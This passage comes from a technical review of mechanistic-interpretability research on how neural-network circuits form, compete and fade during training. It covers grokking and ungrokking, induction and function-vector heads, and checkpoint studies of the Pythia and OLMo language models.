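where *k* is a whole number that sets the frequency. Each term has its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One frequency is not enough, because at *k* = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At *k* = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two terms together give it about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. This network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent.

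Nanda and colleagues then ran similar tests on earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the general circuit forms. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and so remain mostly intact, which keeps the excluded loss low while the network relies on memory.

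| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit therefore forms well before the network does well on new pairs. Until cleanup, the memorising components interfere with the circuit's answers. When Nanda and colleagues restricted the logits to the five frequencies, accuracy at these intermediate checkpoints improved. The network's sudden improvement on new pairs comes mostly from the removal of the memorising components.

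Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, drives this removal. The general circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it can solve the task, shrinking the memorising weights reduces the penalty with little loss of accuracy. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. Grokking took longer with less weight decay, and these networks did not grok without regularisation.

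The evidence suggests that training removed the memorised answers, rather than leaving them in place to be outweighed by the general circuit. If they had stayed intact, taking that circuit's contribution out of the logits would have left the network as good on its training pairs as it was at epoch 1,400. Instead, the loss measured this way, called the excluded loss, had risen. But researchers do not know how the network memorises, so they can measure memorisation only as whatever the general algorithm does not explain.

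The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss would therefore have missed a general circuit that used other frequencies and vanished before training ended, and the excluded loss would have counted it as memorisation.

### How generalisation can be lost again

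In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explain why weight decay favours one circuit over the other. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, moving weight from the less efficient one to the more efficient one lowers the total loss. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. In a simple simulation, the general circuit never grew when it was less efficient, and generalisation was not delayed when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

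A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each new pair. A general circuit already gives the right answer for any added pair, so its weights don't need to grow. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random labels, which only memorisation can fit, and comparing them with networks that relied almost entirely on the general circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the general ones did not.

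On a small enough dataset, memorisation should therefore be the more efficient solution, and a network that has already grokked should go back to it. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continuing on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. They called this "ungrokking". Networks often lose an ability when they train on new material, but these networks had already trained on every pair in the subset.

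The final accuracy depended on the size of the subset and hardly on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because efficiency matters only when there is weight decay, but the strength of the decay does not change which circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking in other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

In both ungrokking and the fading of in-context learning, a working general solution gives way to a memorising one. In-context learning can fade without any change in the data, but in ungrokking the experimenters make memorisation easier by removing data. Weight decay does not always favour general solutions. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, it removed in-context learning once memorisation had made that ability unnecessary.

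Near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, both can remain. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new pairs. Another network stayed at about 55 percent for 10 million epochs, then rose to 100 percent as its weights suddenly shrank. Varma and colleagues suspect that it replaced one general circuit with a more efficient one, but they did not trace the circuits to check. If they are right, general circuits can also be transient during grokking.

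The critical dataset size depends on what a network has already learned as well as on the data. Networks that had already grokked kept an accuracy of about 70 percent when training continued on 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy.

Whether the losing circuit is removed or only outweighed depends on how far the dataset is from the critical size. Varma and colleagues compared the logits from the two circuits after ungrokking and found that their ratio changed smoothly, by six orders of magnitude, as dataset size varied. At intermediate ratios both circuits contribute to the output, while at the extremes one contributes almost nothing. The measurement is approximate because both circuits favour the same answers on the training pairs, so some of the memorising circuit's contribution may be attributed to the general circuit.

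The account is also incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may similarly tend toward efficient circuits.

### From single tokens to pairs

In some tasks, a network replaces an early general solution with a better general one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where the probability of each token depends on the one before it. Each sequence came from a newly drawn chain, so the network could not memorise the probabilities and had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

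Take the invented sequence A B A B A C A B A. A appears five times, B three times and C once, so a network that counts single tokens predicts another A, with probability 5/9. But A has never followed A. After the first four A's came B three times and C once. To count pairs, the network uses

(number of times the token followed A + 1)/(number of tokens that followed A + number of possible tokens)

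which gives B a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 57 percent, and A only 14 percent. The added 1 keeps a pair that has not yet occurred from having zero probability. This is the best estimate when all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance.

The transformers first gave every token the same probability. Their predictions quickly came close to those based on single-token counts, then improved only slightly for a long time. Finally, the predictions shifted rapidly away from the single-token method and toward one based on pair counts. When each token depended on the previous two, the predictions progressed from single-token counts to pair counts and then to triple counts.

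The final circuit is an induction circuit that averages over every earlier occurrence of the current token. Edelman and colleagues also built a simplified model in which both methods, counting single tokens and counting pairs, use the same parameters. Some parameters set how far back the first layer attends, and others set which tokens the second layer matches. To count single tokens, the first layer attends to the current position and the second matches every token. To count pairs, the first layer attends one position back and the second matches only identical tokens.

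In the simplified model, the later solution reuses the earlier one's parameters. The transformers' attention changed in a similar way, which suggests that they also reuse parameters, but attention patterns alone are not enough to establish this.

The early solution probably slows down the later one. Edelman and colleagues trained some transformers on chains where single-token counts gave no useful information, and these networks learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The simplified model may explain why. On ordinary chains, its first training step mostly strengthens the first layer's attention to the current position, which is right for counting single tokens but wrong for counting pairs. This strong preference is absent on the altered chains. Singh and colleagues found a different relationship with handwritten characters, where parts of the slower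 strategy helped the faster one to form.

### Four methods for a fixed set of chains

If the chains come from a fixed set, the network can also store them. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used sets of 4 to 2,048 ten-state chains and described the networks' behaviour with four methods. In each method, the network counts either single tokens or pairs of tokens, then either predicts directly from the counts or uses them to infer which stored chain generated the sequence.

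To extend the example, suppose the training set has only two chains:

- In chain 1, A leads to B 90 percent of the time and to C 10 percent of the time, and both B and C always lead back to A.
- In chain 2, every token is A with probability 50 percent, B with 45 percent and C with 5 percent, whatever came before.

In the long run, both chains produce A, B and C in the same proportions. Single-token counts therefore cannot distinguish them, but pairs can. After A B A B A C A B A, the four methods predict:

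| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count single tokens | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Count pairs | 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Identify the stored chain from single tokens | 25.0% | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Identify the stored chain from pairs | 0.2% | 89.8% | 10.0% |

The last method is the most accurate on the training chains. On a new chain, counting pairs works best because the model has not stored that chain's probabilities.

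Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the methods apart. The first was to shuffle a sequence, which leaves its single-token counts unchanged but breaks up its pairs of adjacent tokens, so it should affect only a network that uses pairs. The second was to compare a network's predictions for a new chain with the training chains and with an equally large set of random chains. If the network relies on stored chains, its predictions should be closer to the training chains.

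With 64 chains, the network moved from counting single tokens to counting pairs, and after about 1,000 steps it slowly shifted towards using pairs to identify stored chains. Its loss on training chains changed smoothly throughout. To follow the shift, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four methods' predictions to the network's predictions at each checkpoint. They calculated the weights using only sequences from the training chains, yet the weights also predicted how performance on new chains would rise and then fall.

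Such a fit does not identify the mechanism, so Park and colleagues also examined the weights. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from neurons in the MLP blocks once the network had returned to using stored chains, but not while it was counting pairs. This suggests that the stored chains were not already fully formed while the network was using the general method. The researchers regard this evidence as preliminary, and it provides little information about what happened to the pair-counting circuit afterwards.

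When the embeddings were made four times wider, pair counting needed 16 times as many chains to appear, or 1,024. Park and colleagues suggest that their wider networks learned to use stored chains sooner, which kept the general method from taking over. In the Omniglot experiments, by contrast, greater width made in-context learning last longer.

In the same task, Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits for the single-token stages. In the earliest circuit, layer 1 attends almost evenly to the whole sequence, and an MLP block turns the resulting average into a prediction. The current token plays essentially no part. When the network begins to use pairs, attention in layer 1 suddenly concentrates on the previous token, and the layer stops averaging.

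The later move to memorisation changes layer 2 instead, so the network can reuse a different layer at each transition. This evidence is stronger than attention patterns alone because networks restricted to slightly modified versions of the traced circuits kept much of their performance.

Gibson and colleagues also measured how long the general pair method lasted before memorisation replaced it. With *K* chains, its lifetime was roughly proportional to 1/(*K*₂\* − *K*)², where *K*₂\* is an estimated threshold. Halving the gap between *K* and this threshold makes the general method last about four times as long. They propose that above the threshold, the network never switches to memorisation because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains.

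This is relevant to the unresolved question of whether high task diversity prevents fading or only delays it. The measurements are more consistent with prevention, but they come from networks below the threshold.

### A new circuit in each phase of meta-learning

An induction circuit can copy an answer from the context, but some tasks require the network to work out a rule from examples and apply it to something new. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, call their version of this problem in-context meta-learning. Each of their three tasks assigned one of 32 labels to each of 64 classes of item. A sequence contained four labelled items from one task, then a query item that was not among them. The network had to infer the task from the examples and recall the query's label in that task.

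The main network had two attention layers followed by an MLP block. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and its attention changed each time.

| Phase | Attention in layer 1 | Attention in layer 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query to itself | Query to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | Query to the labels in the context | Query to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label to the item before it | Query to the labels in the context | 100% |

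In phase 1, the network ignores the examples and in effect guesses among the labels that the query has in the three tasks. In phase 2, it forms a less obvious circuit that uses the examples' labels but ignores which items they belong to. In phase 3, it connects each label with its item and can identify the task.

Minegishi and colleagues explain how this can help in a simpler version with two tasks, where every class in a task has its own label. Suppose the query's label is 3 in one task and 7 in the other. If 3 appears in the context, it belongs to a different item, so the sequence cannot come from the task in which 3 is the query's label, and the answer must be 7. With *K* classes and four examples, one of the two candidates appears in the context with probability 4/(*K* − 1). For nine classes this is one half, so the network could determine the label half the time and would choose between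 the two at random otherwise, for an accuracy of 75 percent. Networks restricted to this circuit closely matched the predicted accuracies.

In the full version, classes within a task can share a label, so this elimination does not work. The labels can presumably still make some tasks more likely than others.

The attention measurements suggest reuse. In phase 2, layer 1's attention moves from the query to the labels, and in phase 3, layer 2 starts attending to the labels as well. But at least some of the associations stored in phase 1 must remain, because the context never contains the answer's link to the query and the finished network still has to recall it from the weights. The strategy that disappears is recalling labels without using the context.

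It is less clear what happens to the phase 2 circuit. Its defining attention pattern runs from the query to the labels, while the new pattern in layer 1 runs from each label to the item before it. Because the two patterns start at different positions, one head could in principle do both. Ablating layer 1's attention at the query in the finished network would show whether the answer still depends on that attention.

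In networks with several heads per layer, different heads could develop different circuits at the same time. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, although the measures of attention still changed abruptly.

### From meaning to output labels

Training can also replace the way a network arranges its inputs. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this by comparing the vectors that transformers produce for different inputs. In its simplest artificial language, each input combines an ID number, a shade of one of two colours and a variant of one of four shapes. For example, "768, dark red, small circle" has the label RED_CIRCLE. The 800 inputs share eight labels, and the training procedure treats RED_CIRCLE as no more similar to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_SQUARE.

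Neural collapse, an established theory, predicts that after long training on equally common labels, a network will give all such inputs with the same label the same vector in its last layer. The vectors for different labels will be equally far apart. If the network instead arranged inputs by meaning, a red circle would lie closer to a red square, which shares its colour, than to a blue square.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the similarity between every pair of inputs at each stage of training and compared the results with an arrangement by meaning and an arrangement by label. The match with meaning rose early and then declined. The match with label rose later, especially in larger networks. In the largest, with eight layers, similarity reflected shared colours and shapes at epoch 30, but by epoch 10,000 it depended much more on whether two inputs had the same label. Two more complicated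 languages showed the same sequence.

Inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so clustering by label alone could look like an arrangement by meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only pairs with different labels and still found the early arrangement by meaning.

These measurements show that the structure in the network's representations of its inputs is transient, but not that it ever formed a circuit that drove behaviour. Training also did not necessarily erase the structure from the whole network. The arrangement by label was generally strongest near the output, and the arrangement by meaning could remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers.

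## Do circuits come and go in language models trained on text?

Researchers can train a small network as often as they like and save a checkpoint whenever something changes. Language models cost far more to train, so most studies of their development use checkpoints that others have published, usually those of the Pythia model family. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, eleven from the first 512 steps and the rest at intervals of 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) judged Pythia the only available family with checkpoints early enough to show induction heads forming, which happens between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training.

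These checkpoints show heads changing function and circuits moving from one set of heads to another. They provide much less evidence that in-context learning itself fades.

### A temporary preference for the wrong name

The most detailed case is the early failure that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia. The task, indirect object identification, is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with Mary, not with the repeated name, John. They compare only the logits of the two names, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Accuracy starts near 50 percent, falls well below it, and then climbs to nearly 100 percent.

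| Model | Step with the lowest accuracy | Accuracy at that step | Logit difference at that step | Logit difference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2,000 | 31.7% | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| Pythia 410M | 2,000 | 29.3% | −0.702 | +3.093 |
| Pythia 1B | 1,000 | 36.3% | −0.543 | +3.226 |

Someone reading the model's output would probably not notice the failure. At step 2,000, the 160M model's most probable next token was neither name on 98.7 percent of the prompts. On average, it gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4 percent and the correct name 1.2 percent. Its loss on ordinary text could therefore keep falling despite this bias between two unlikely continuations.

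Dahiya and Blondin also found the bias in nine more 160M models from PolyPythia, a collection of Pythia models retrained with a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights. All nine fell below chance, with lowest accuracies between 14.7 and 36.3 percent. The bias also appeared when the wording changed. At step 2,000, the original 160M model chose correctly on only one of 34 handwritten sentences with varied syntax.

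### The heads that copy the repeated name

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head at a time at the last position of the prompt. They selected the heads whose replacement made the model favor the correct name more, which were 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model. They then measured the effect of this same set on prompts with other names and sentences, so that the way they had chosen the heads could not inflate the result.

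Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. An output from a single other prompt would carry a particular name, and might help only by adding a competitor to John. At the point of lowest accuracy, the replacement improved the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. On a stricter measure, which also requires the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, the improvement was statistically clear only in the 160M and 410M models.

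This shows that the heads favour the wrong name, but not that they copy it. In a second experiment, Dahiya and Blondin kept the prompt the same and replaced only the information that these heads read from the first "John", using information from a prompt with a different name in that position. In the 160M model, John's logit fell by 2.025 and the other name's rose by 2.257. Heads that simply boosted whichever name was repeated would have kept supporting John, so these heads were copying the name they read.

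To test whether other heads that attend to names would have the same effect, Dahiya and Blondin assembled 200 alternative sets from the same layers, matched to the chosen heads on features such as attention to each name and strength of output. On the prompts for this comparison, replacing the chosen heads in the 160M model improved the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing the alternatives changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. The result was much less clear in a separately trained 160M model, where the chosen set scored 0.319 and the best alternative scored 0.316.

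Two other explanations did not fit the results. One was that the model gives a name extra support when it matches an earlier one. If so, two Johns together should raise John's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects, but in the 160M model they raised it by about 1.05 less. Dahiya and Blondin also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes whether the name at the second "John" has occurred before. If this signal caused the error, removing it should have raised accuracy, but subtracting it with increasing strength lowered accuracy from 31.7 to 23.0 percent.

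### The head that later suppresses it

In the finished 160M model, head L8H9 attends from the last position to the second "John" and lowers John's logit. Dahiya and Blondin chose to follow this head back through training because replacing its output weakened the finished model's preference for Mary more than replacing any other head's output did.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to John's logit |
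|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head was almost inactive when the model did worst and became strongly active as accuracy recovered. Attention in the corresponding heads of the larger models also rose from low to high, though in the 410M model it reached 0.722 at step 3,000 and then fell to 0.336 by the end.

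At step 2,000, the head differed from its final form in more than the strength of its output. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by 16, accuracy rose only to 36.3 percent. Replacing its weights with those from the end of training had a much larger effect.

| Model | Logit difference after the transplant | Accuracy after the transplant | Share of the gap closed | Share closed by eight random heads |
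|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.849 | 68.7% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | +1.876 | 89.3% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | +0.984 | 81.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The gap is how much the logit difference changes between the point of lowest accuracy and the end of training. The last column is a control in which Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the final weights of eight heads, chosen at random from all heads except the suppressing head and the 20 that most directly promote the correct name. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the suppressing head learned. In the 410M model, transplanting the suppressing head together with the eight heads that most strongly promote the correct name closed 88.1 percent of the gap.

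The transplanted head computes its own activations, so it can help only if the early network already provides usable information about the repeated name. Much of what the head needs must therefore be present by step 2,000, before the head has learned to use it.

### Did a circuit vanish, or did a balance shift?

Dahiya and Blondin describe the failure as a temporary imbalance between two computations that develop at different times. The transplant is good evidence for this. It left the copying heads unchanged, yet the model came to prefer Mary on average, so recovery does not require the copying to disappear.

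The role of the copying heads did change, however. After the recovery, replacing their outputs had a much smaller effect and no longer consistently helped. In the 160M model, the set of heads that had worked against the correct answer eventually supported it. This could happen even if the heads still copied names in much the same way. To rank Mary highly, a model has to get her name from the context, and heads that copy names can help as long as another part of the model suppresses John. The circuit for this task in OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2 Small also contains heads that move names to the output and heads that suppress the repeated name.

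Removing the suppressing head from the finished model does not bring back the preference for John. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output with an average, accuracy stayed at 77.7 percent in the 160M model, 90.0 percent in the 410M model and 99.3 percent in the 1B model. The loss of that preference therefore can't be explained only by this one head outweighing an otherwise unchanged copying circuit. Other heads may also suppress John, and a separate search found 14 heads that do so in the 160M model. Alternatively, the copying heads may no longer favour him. Ablating all 14 at once and checking whether the finished model again prefers John would help to decide between these possibilities.

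The evidence therefore shows that the copying circuit had a temporary causal role before suppression developed, but not that training erased the circuit.

### Other models and other tasks

Larger Pythia models also fall below chance during training, to 29.7 percent at 2.8 billion parameters, 32.3 percent at 6.9 billion and 42.0 percent at 12 billion. In the two largest, replacing the residual stream at the second "John" improves performance at the lowest point but harms it in the finished model, as in the 160M model.

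Dahiya and Blondin also examined two copies of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers had trained independently. At step 1,500, both copies preferred the repeated name. Replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on a prompt without the repetition improved the logit difference by 1.123 in one copy and 1.472 in the other. Doing the same to the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, both replacements worsened the logit difference. The two copies developed in the same order, although a different head suppressed the repeated name in each.

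The evidence from OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is weaker. An early checkpoint of the 1B model chose correctly 43.7 percent of the time. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" improved its logit difference by only 0.045, while the same replacement lowered the finished model's by 5.137. The effect reversed direction during training, but Dahiya and Blondin did not trace the copying heads in OLMo.

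Their results on other tasks are mixed:

- A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 23. Replacing the information at "23" helped at step 1,000 and did harm at the end in all three main Pythia models. The 410M model was already above chance at step 1,000, so a component's role can reverse without a visible failure.
- When a prompt stated two countries' capitals and then asked for the first again, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent at step 512 to 8.3 percent at step 3,000, and ended at 91.7 percent. A head that later suppressed the wrong capital was inactive during the fall.
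- When the model had to match a verb to its subject despite a distracting noun, replacing the information at the distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout training, with no reversal.

Researchers don't yet know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once copying has made John a likely answer, or the order may come from the training data. To test whether data alone can produce the pattern, Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 percent of the sequences, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the right answer was the middle one. All ten networks temporarily fell below chance on the rarer kind, and in nine of them the effect of replacing the repeated symbol also reversed. Data with a common rule and a rare exception is therefore enough to produce a similar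 failure.

It is less clear that ordinary text produces the full sequence in small models. Dahiya and Blondin trained two GPT-2-style models on web text. Both developed a mild preference for the repeated name, but neither then developed the strong preference for the correct name seen in Pythia. Dahiya and Blondin limit their account of copying followed by suppression to the 160M, 410M and 1B Pythia models. Most checkpoints of these models are 1,000 steps apart, so they can't date the changes precisely.

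### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Induction heads, the central components of in-context learning in many small transformers, can also change their function in language models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with function-vector heads, which output a representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Suppose a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "tall: short", then gives "early:". An induction head would copy a token from the prompt, while a function-vector head would contribute something like "give the opposite", which later components use to produce "late".

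Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both functions. For induction, they measured attention on repeated random tokens, following Olsson and colleagues' definition. For function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a ten-example prompt so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

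They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. The two functions were still related, since in most models the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

Removing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads and removed only the other induction heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Because the two kinds of head overlap, earlier studies may have attributed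 effects of function-vector heads to induction heads.

Induction heads also appeared earlier in training than function-vector heads, at about step 1,000 compared with about step 16,000 across seven Pythia models. Many of the heads that ended with high function-vector scores had earlier reached induction scores similar to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction, since those that ended as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout training.

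Yin and Steinhardt consider two interpretations and favour the one in which induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism and is replaced once that mechanism develops. Singh and colleagues found something similar with handwritten characters, where a new strategy took over parts of an old one. The favoured interpretation does not explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

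In the second interpretation, the heads carry out both functions at once, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt object that ablating function-vector heads without strong induction scores has a large effect, which would be surprising if the mechanism depended on combining the two functions. But this ablation left out only the top 2 percent of induction heads, so the heads it removed could have had induction scores just below that cutoff and still carried out some induction.

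Both scores also come from only eight checkpoints per model, and the induction score measures attention, not whether the head still affects the output. Ablating the changing heads at successive checkpoints, on sequences that require literal copying, would show whether they had stopped contributing to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads need them to form.

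### Different heads for the same task

In other cases the behaviour stays the same while the components behind it change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four tasks through Pythia's training. According to the summary in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), they found that the algorithm stayed stable while the circuit's size and components could change.

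Yao and colleagues studied one of these tasks, subject-verb agreement, at the level of individual neurons in Pythia 1B and ten training runs of Pythia 410M. The model has to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Up to step 512, the models always preferred the singular, so almost no pair was correct. Median accuracy across the ten 410M runs reached 96.9 percent by step 2,000, then fell to 91.7 percent by the end of training. Pythia 1B fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent.

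Yao and colleagues used the difference in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one to measure what each component contributes. A component's necessity is the share of this difference that disappears when an average replaces its activation. Its sufficiency is how far the prediction moves towards the other verb when its activation comes from the other sentence in the pair. In the finished 1B model the difference is 3.48, so an ablation that reduces it to 0.76 removes 78 percent.

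They then estimated how many neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50 percent on both measures. The number generally fell during the first half of training and then levelled off. In Pythia 1B, however, the estimate fell from 42 neurons at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. But a core of neurons stayed in use. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. In two of the 410M runs, the number jumped back up at points where the training loss had also spiked.

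The heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more completely. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15, L15H7 and L15H2, carried nearly all of this information at first. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13, L13H7, had become the most important, and it stayed so. L15H2 remained as a weaker second route. None of the 11 models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. As the heads changed in Pythia 1B, the neurons that had worked through L15H7 came to use both routes, and then mostly L13H7.

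Yao and colleagues reproduced most of the finished 1B model's agreement behaviour with head L13H7 and only 18 neurons. This circuit had a necessity of 78 percent and a sufficiency of 83 percent. Using the same head with all the MLP neurons at the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised these figures to 83 and 88 percent. The researchers chose some of the 18 neurons by hand and do not claim that the circuit is complete or the smallest possible.

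The early route through L15H7 is closer to a transient circuit than the copying heads in the naming task are. It drove a behaviour that the model kept, and then another route took over. The measurements do not show whether training removed the early route. L15H7 may still work but have no effect, because L13H7 is two layers earlier and may already have supplied the subject's number. Ablating L13H7 in the finished model and testing whether L15H7 takes over would show whether the early route is gone or just unused.

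Yao and colleagues compare this development to grokking. However, the early agreement circuit already worked on sentences they had not used to find it, so the change looks more like one general solution replacing another. They suggest that the diffuse circuit is a scaffold for the sparse one, but they have not tested this or explained why the circuit shrinks.

### Turnover among induction heads

The heads that make up induction circuits also change during training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its weights for each token, at up to ten checkpoints per model. Each test sequence contained random tokens, with one pair, A B, followed later by a second A. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

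In each model, of the heads that passed this test either when the circuit first formed or at the end, only about a third passed at both points. In OLMo, the difference came entirely from heads that joined later. In Pythia and OLMoE, some strong early heads also dropped out. When the circuit formed in OLMoE, its two strongest heads attended to B at 165 and 156 times the baseline. By the end, they did so at 3 and 1 times the baseline.

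Xu then ablated the heads that had dropped out, to see whether they still contributed to copying. The three in Pythia had come to attend mainly to the first token of the sequence. Removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. Induction heads normally attend to the first token when there is no match, but Xu's sequences always contained a match, so these heads had stopped responding to matches.

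In OLMoE, removing the heads that had dropped out still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end of training. One of them had also come to attend to the first token, and removing it alone made little difference. The two strongest had come to attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which Xu regards as another step in the induction computation. Removing one of these alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, even though it no longer had the attention pattern of an induction head. A falling induction score can therefore mean either that a head has left the circuit or that it now performs a different step in it. The same ambiguity applies to the declining scores that Yin and Steinhardt observed.

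Xu studied only one training run of each of the three models. The turnover appears in all three, but which heads drop out and what they become may depend on the run.

### Has in-context learning itself faded?

A model can keep an ability while the attention heads that implement it change, so head turnover alone is not evidence that in-context learning fades. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy, the most common measure of in-context learning, began to rise in the Pythia models at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually throughout training. None of these checkpoint studies shows few-shot learning emerging and then fading during ordinary training on text.

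However, few-shot accuracy is only a loose test of the kind of fading seen in small transformers. When a model is asked for the opposite of "early", it uses the examples in the prompt to recognise the task but takes the answer from its weights. Its accuracy can therefore rise because it has learned more words, even if its ability to learn something new from the prompt has stayed the same or declined. The handwritten-character networks also ended up combining context with stored associations, after losing the ability to use labels given only in the context.

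Copying random tokens is a stricter test because the model cannot have memorised the pairs. Judging by Xu's figures, performance on this test declined. Removing one group of heads from Pythia lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit first formed, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2 percent at that time. The same reasoning gives at least 10.3 percent for OLMoE. At the end of training, accuracy was about 4 to 5 percent.

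Xu does not present this decline as evidence that in-context learning fades, and it would be weak evidence on its own. It comes from one run of each model and from an unnatural task, in which a single pair is hidden among about 250 random tokens. As a model learns more about real text, it may become less likely to repeat a meaningless pair but better at using meaningful repetition. Still, the decline shows that literal copying and few-shot accuracy can move in opposite directions during training.

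The answer also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt measured it both as few-shot accuracy and in Olsson and colleagues' broader sense, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million parameters, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, while the loss difference depended more on induction heads. One of these abilities could therefore weaken while the other improved.

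In-context learning may last longer in language models than in the small networks. In the Omniglot experiments, it lasted longer when there were more classes or each class was rarer. Text constantly introduces names and terms too rare to memorise, so models still benefit from using the context. But a steady rise up to the last checkpoint does not rule out a later decline, as the Omniglot network of 2022 showed.

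A more direct test would give models familiar words with arbitrary labels that change from prompt to prompt, and repeat this at every checkpoint. Good performance would require the model to learn the labels from the context, and prompts with swapped labels would show when it starts to favor what it memorized in training over the context. Public checkpoints for a long test already exist. Those of OLMo 1B run to about 3 trillion tokens and those of OLMoE to about 5 trillion, while Pythia 1B trained on about 300 billion.

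## What does an analysis of the finished model miss?

A finished model's weights can be enough to show how it computes its answers, because a network's output depends only on its weights and its input. A researcher who has traced a circuit in the finished model needs further evidence to explain why the model has this structure or to predict what it will do after more training.

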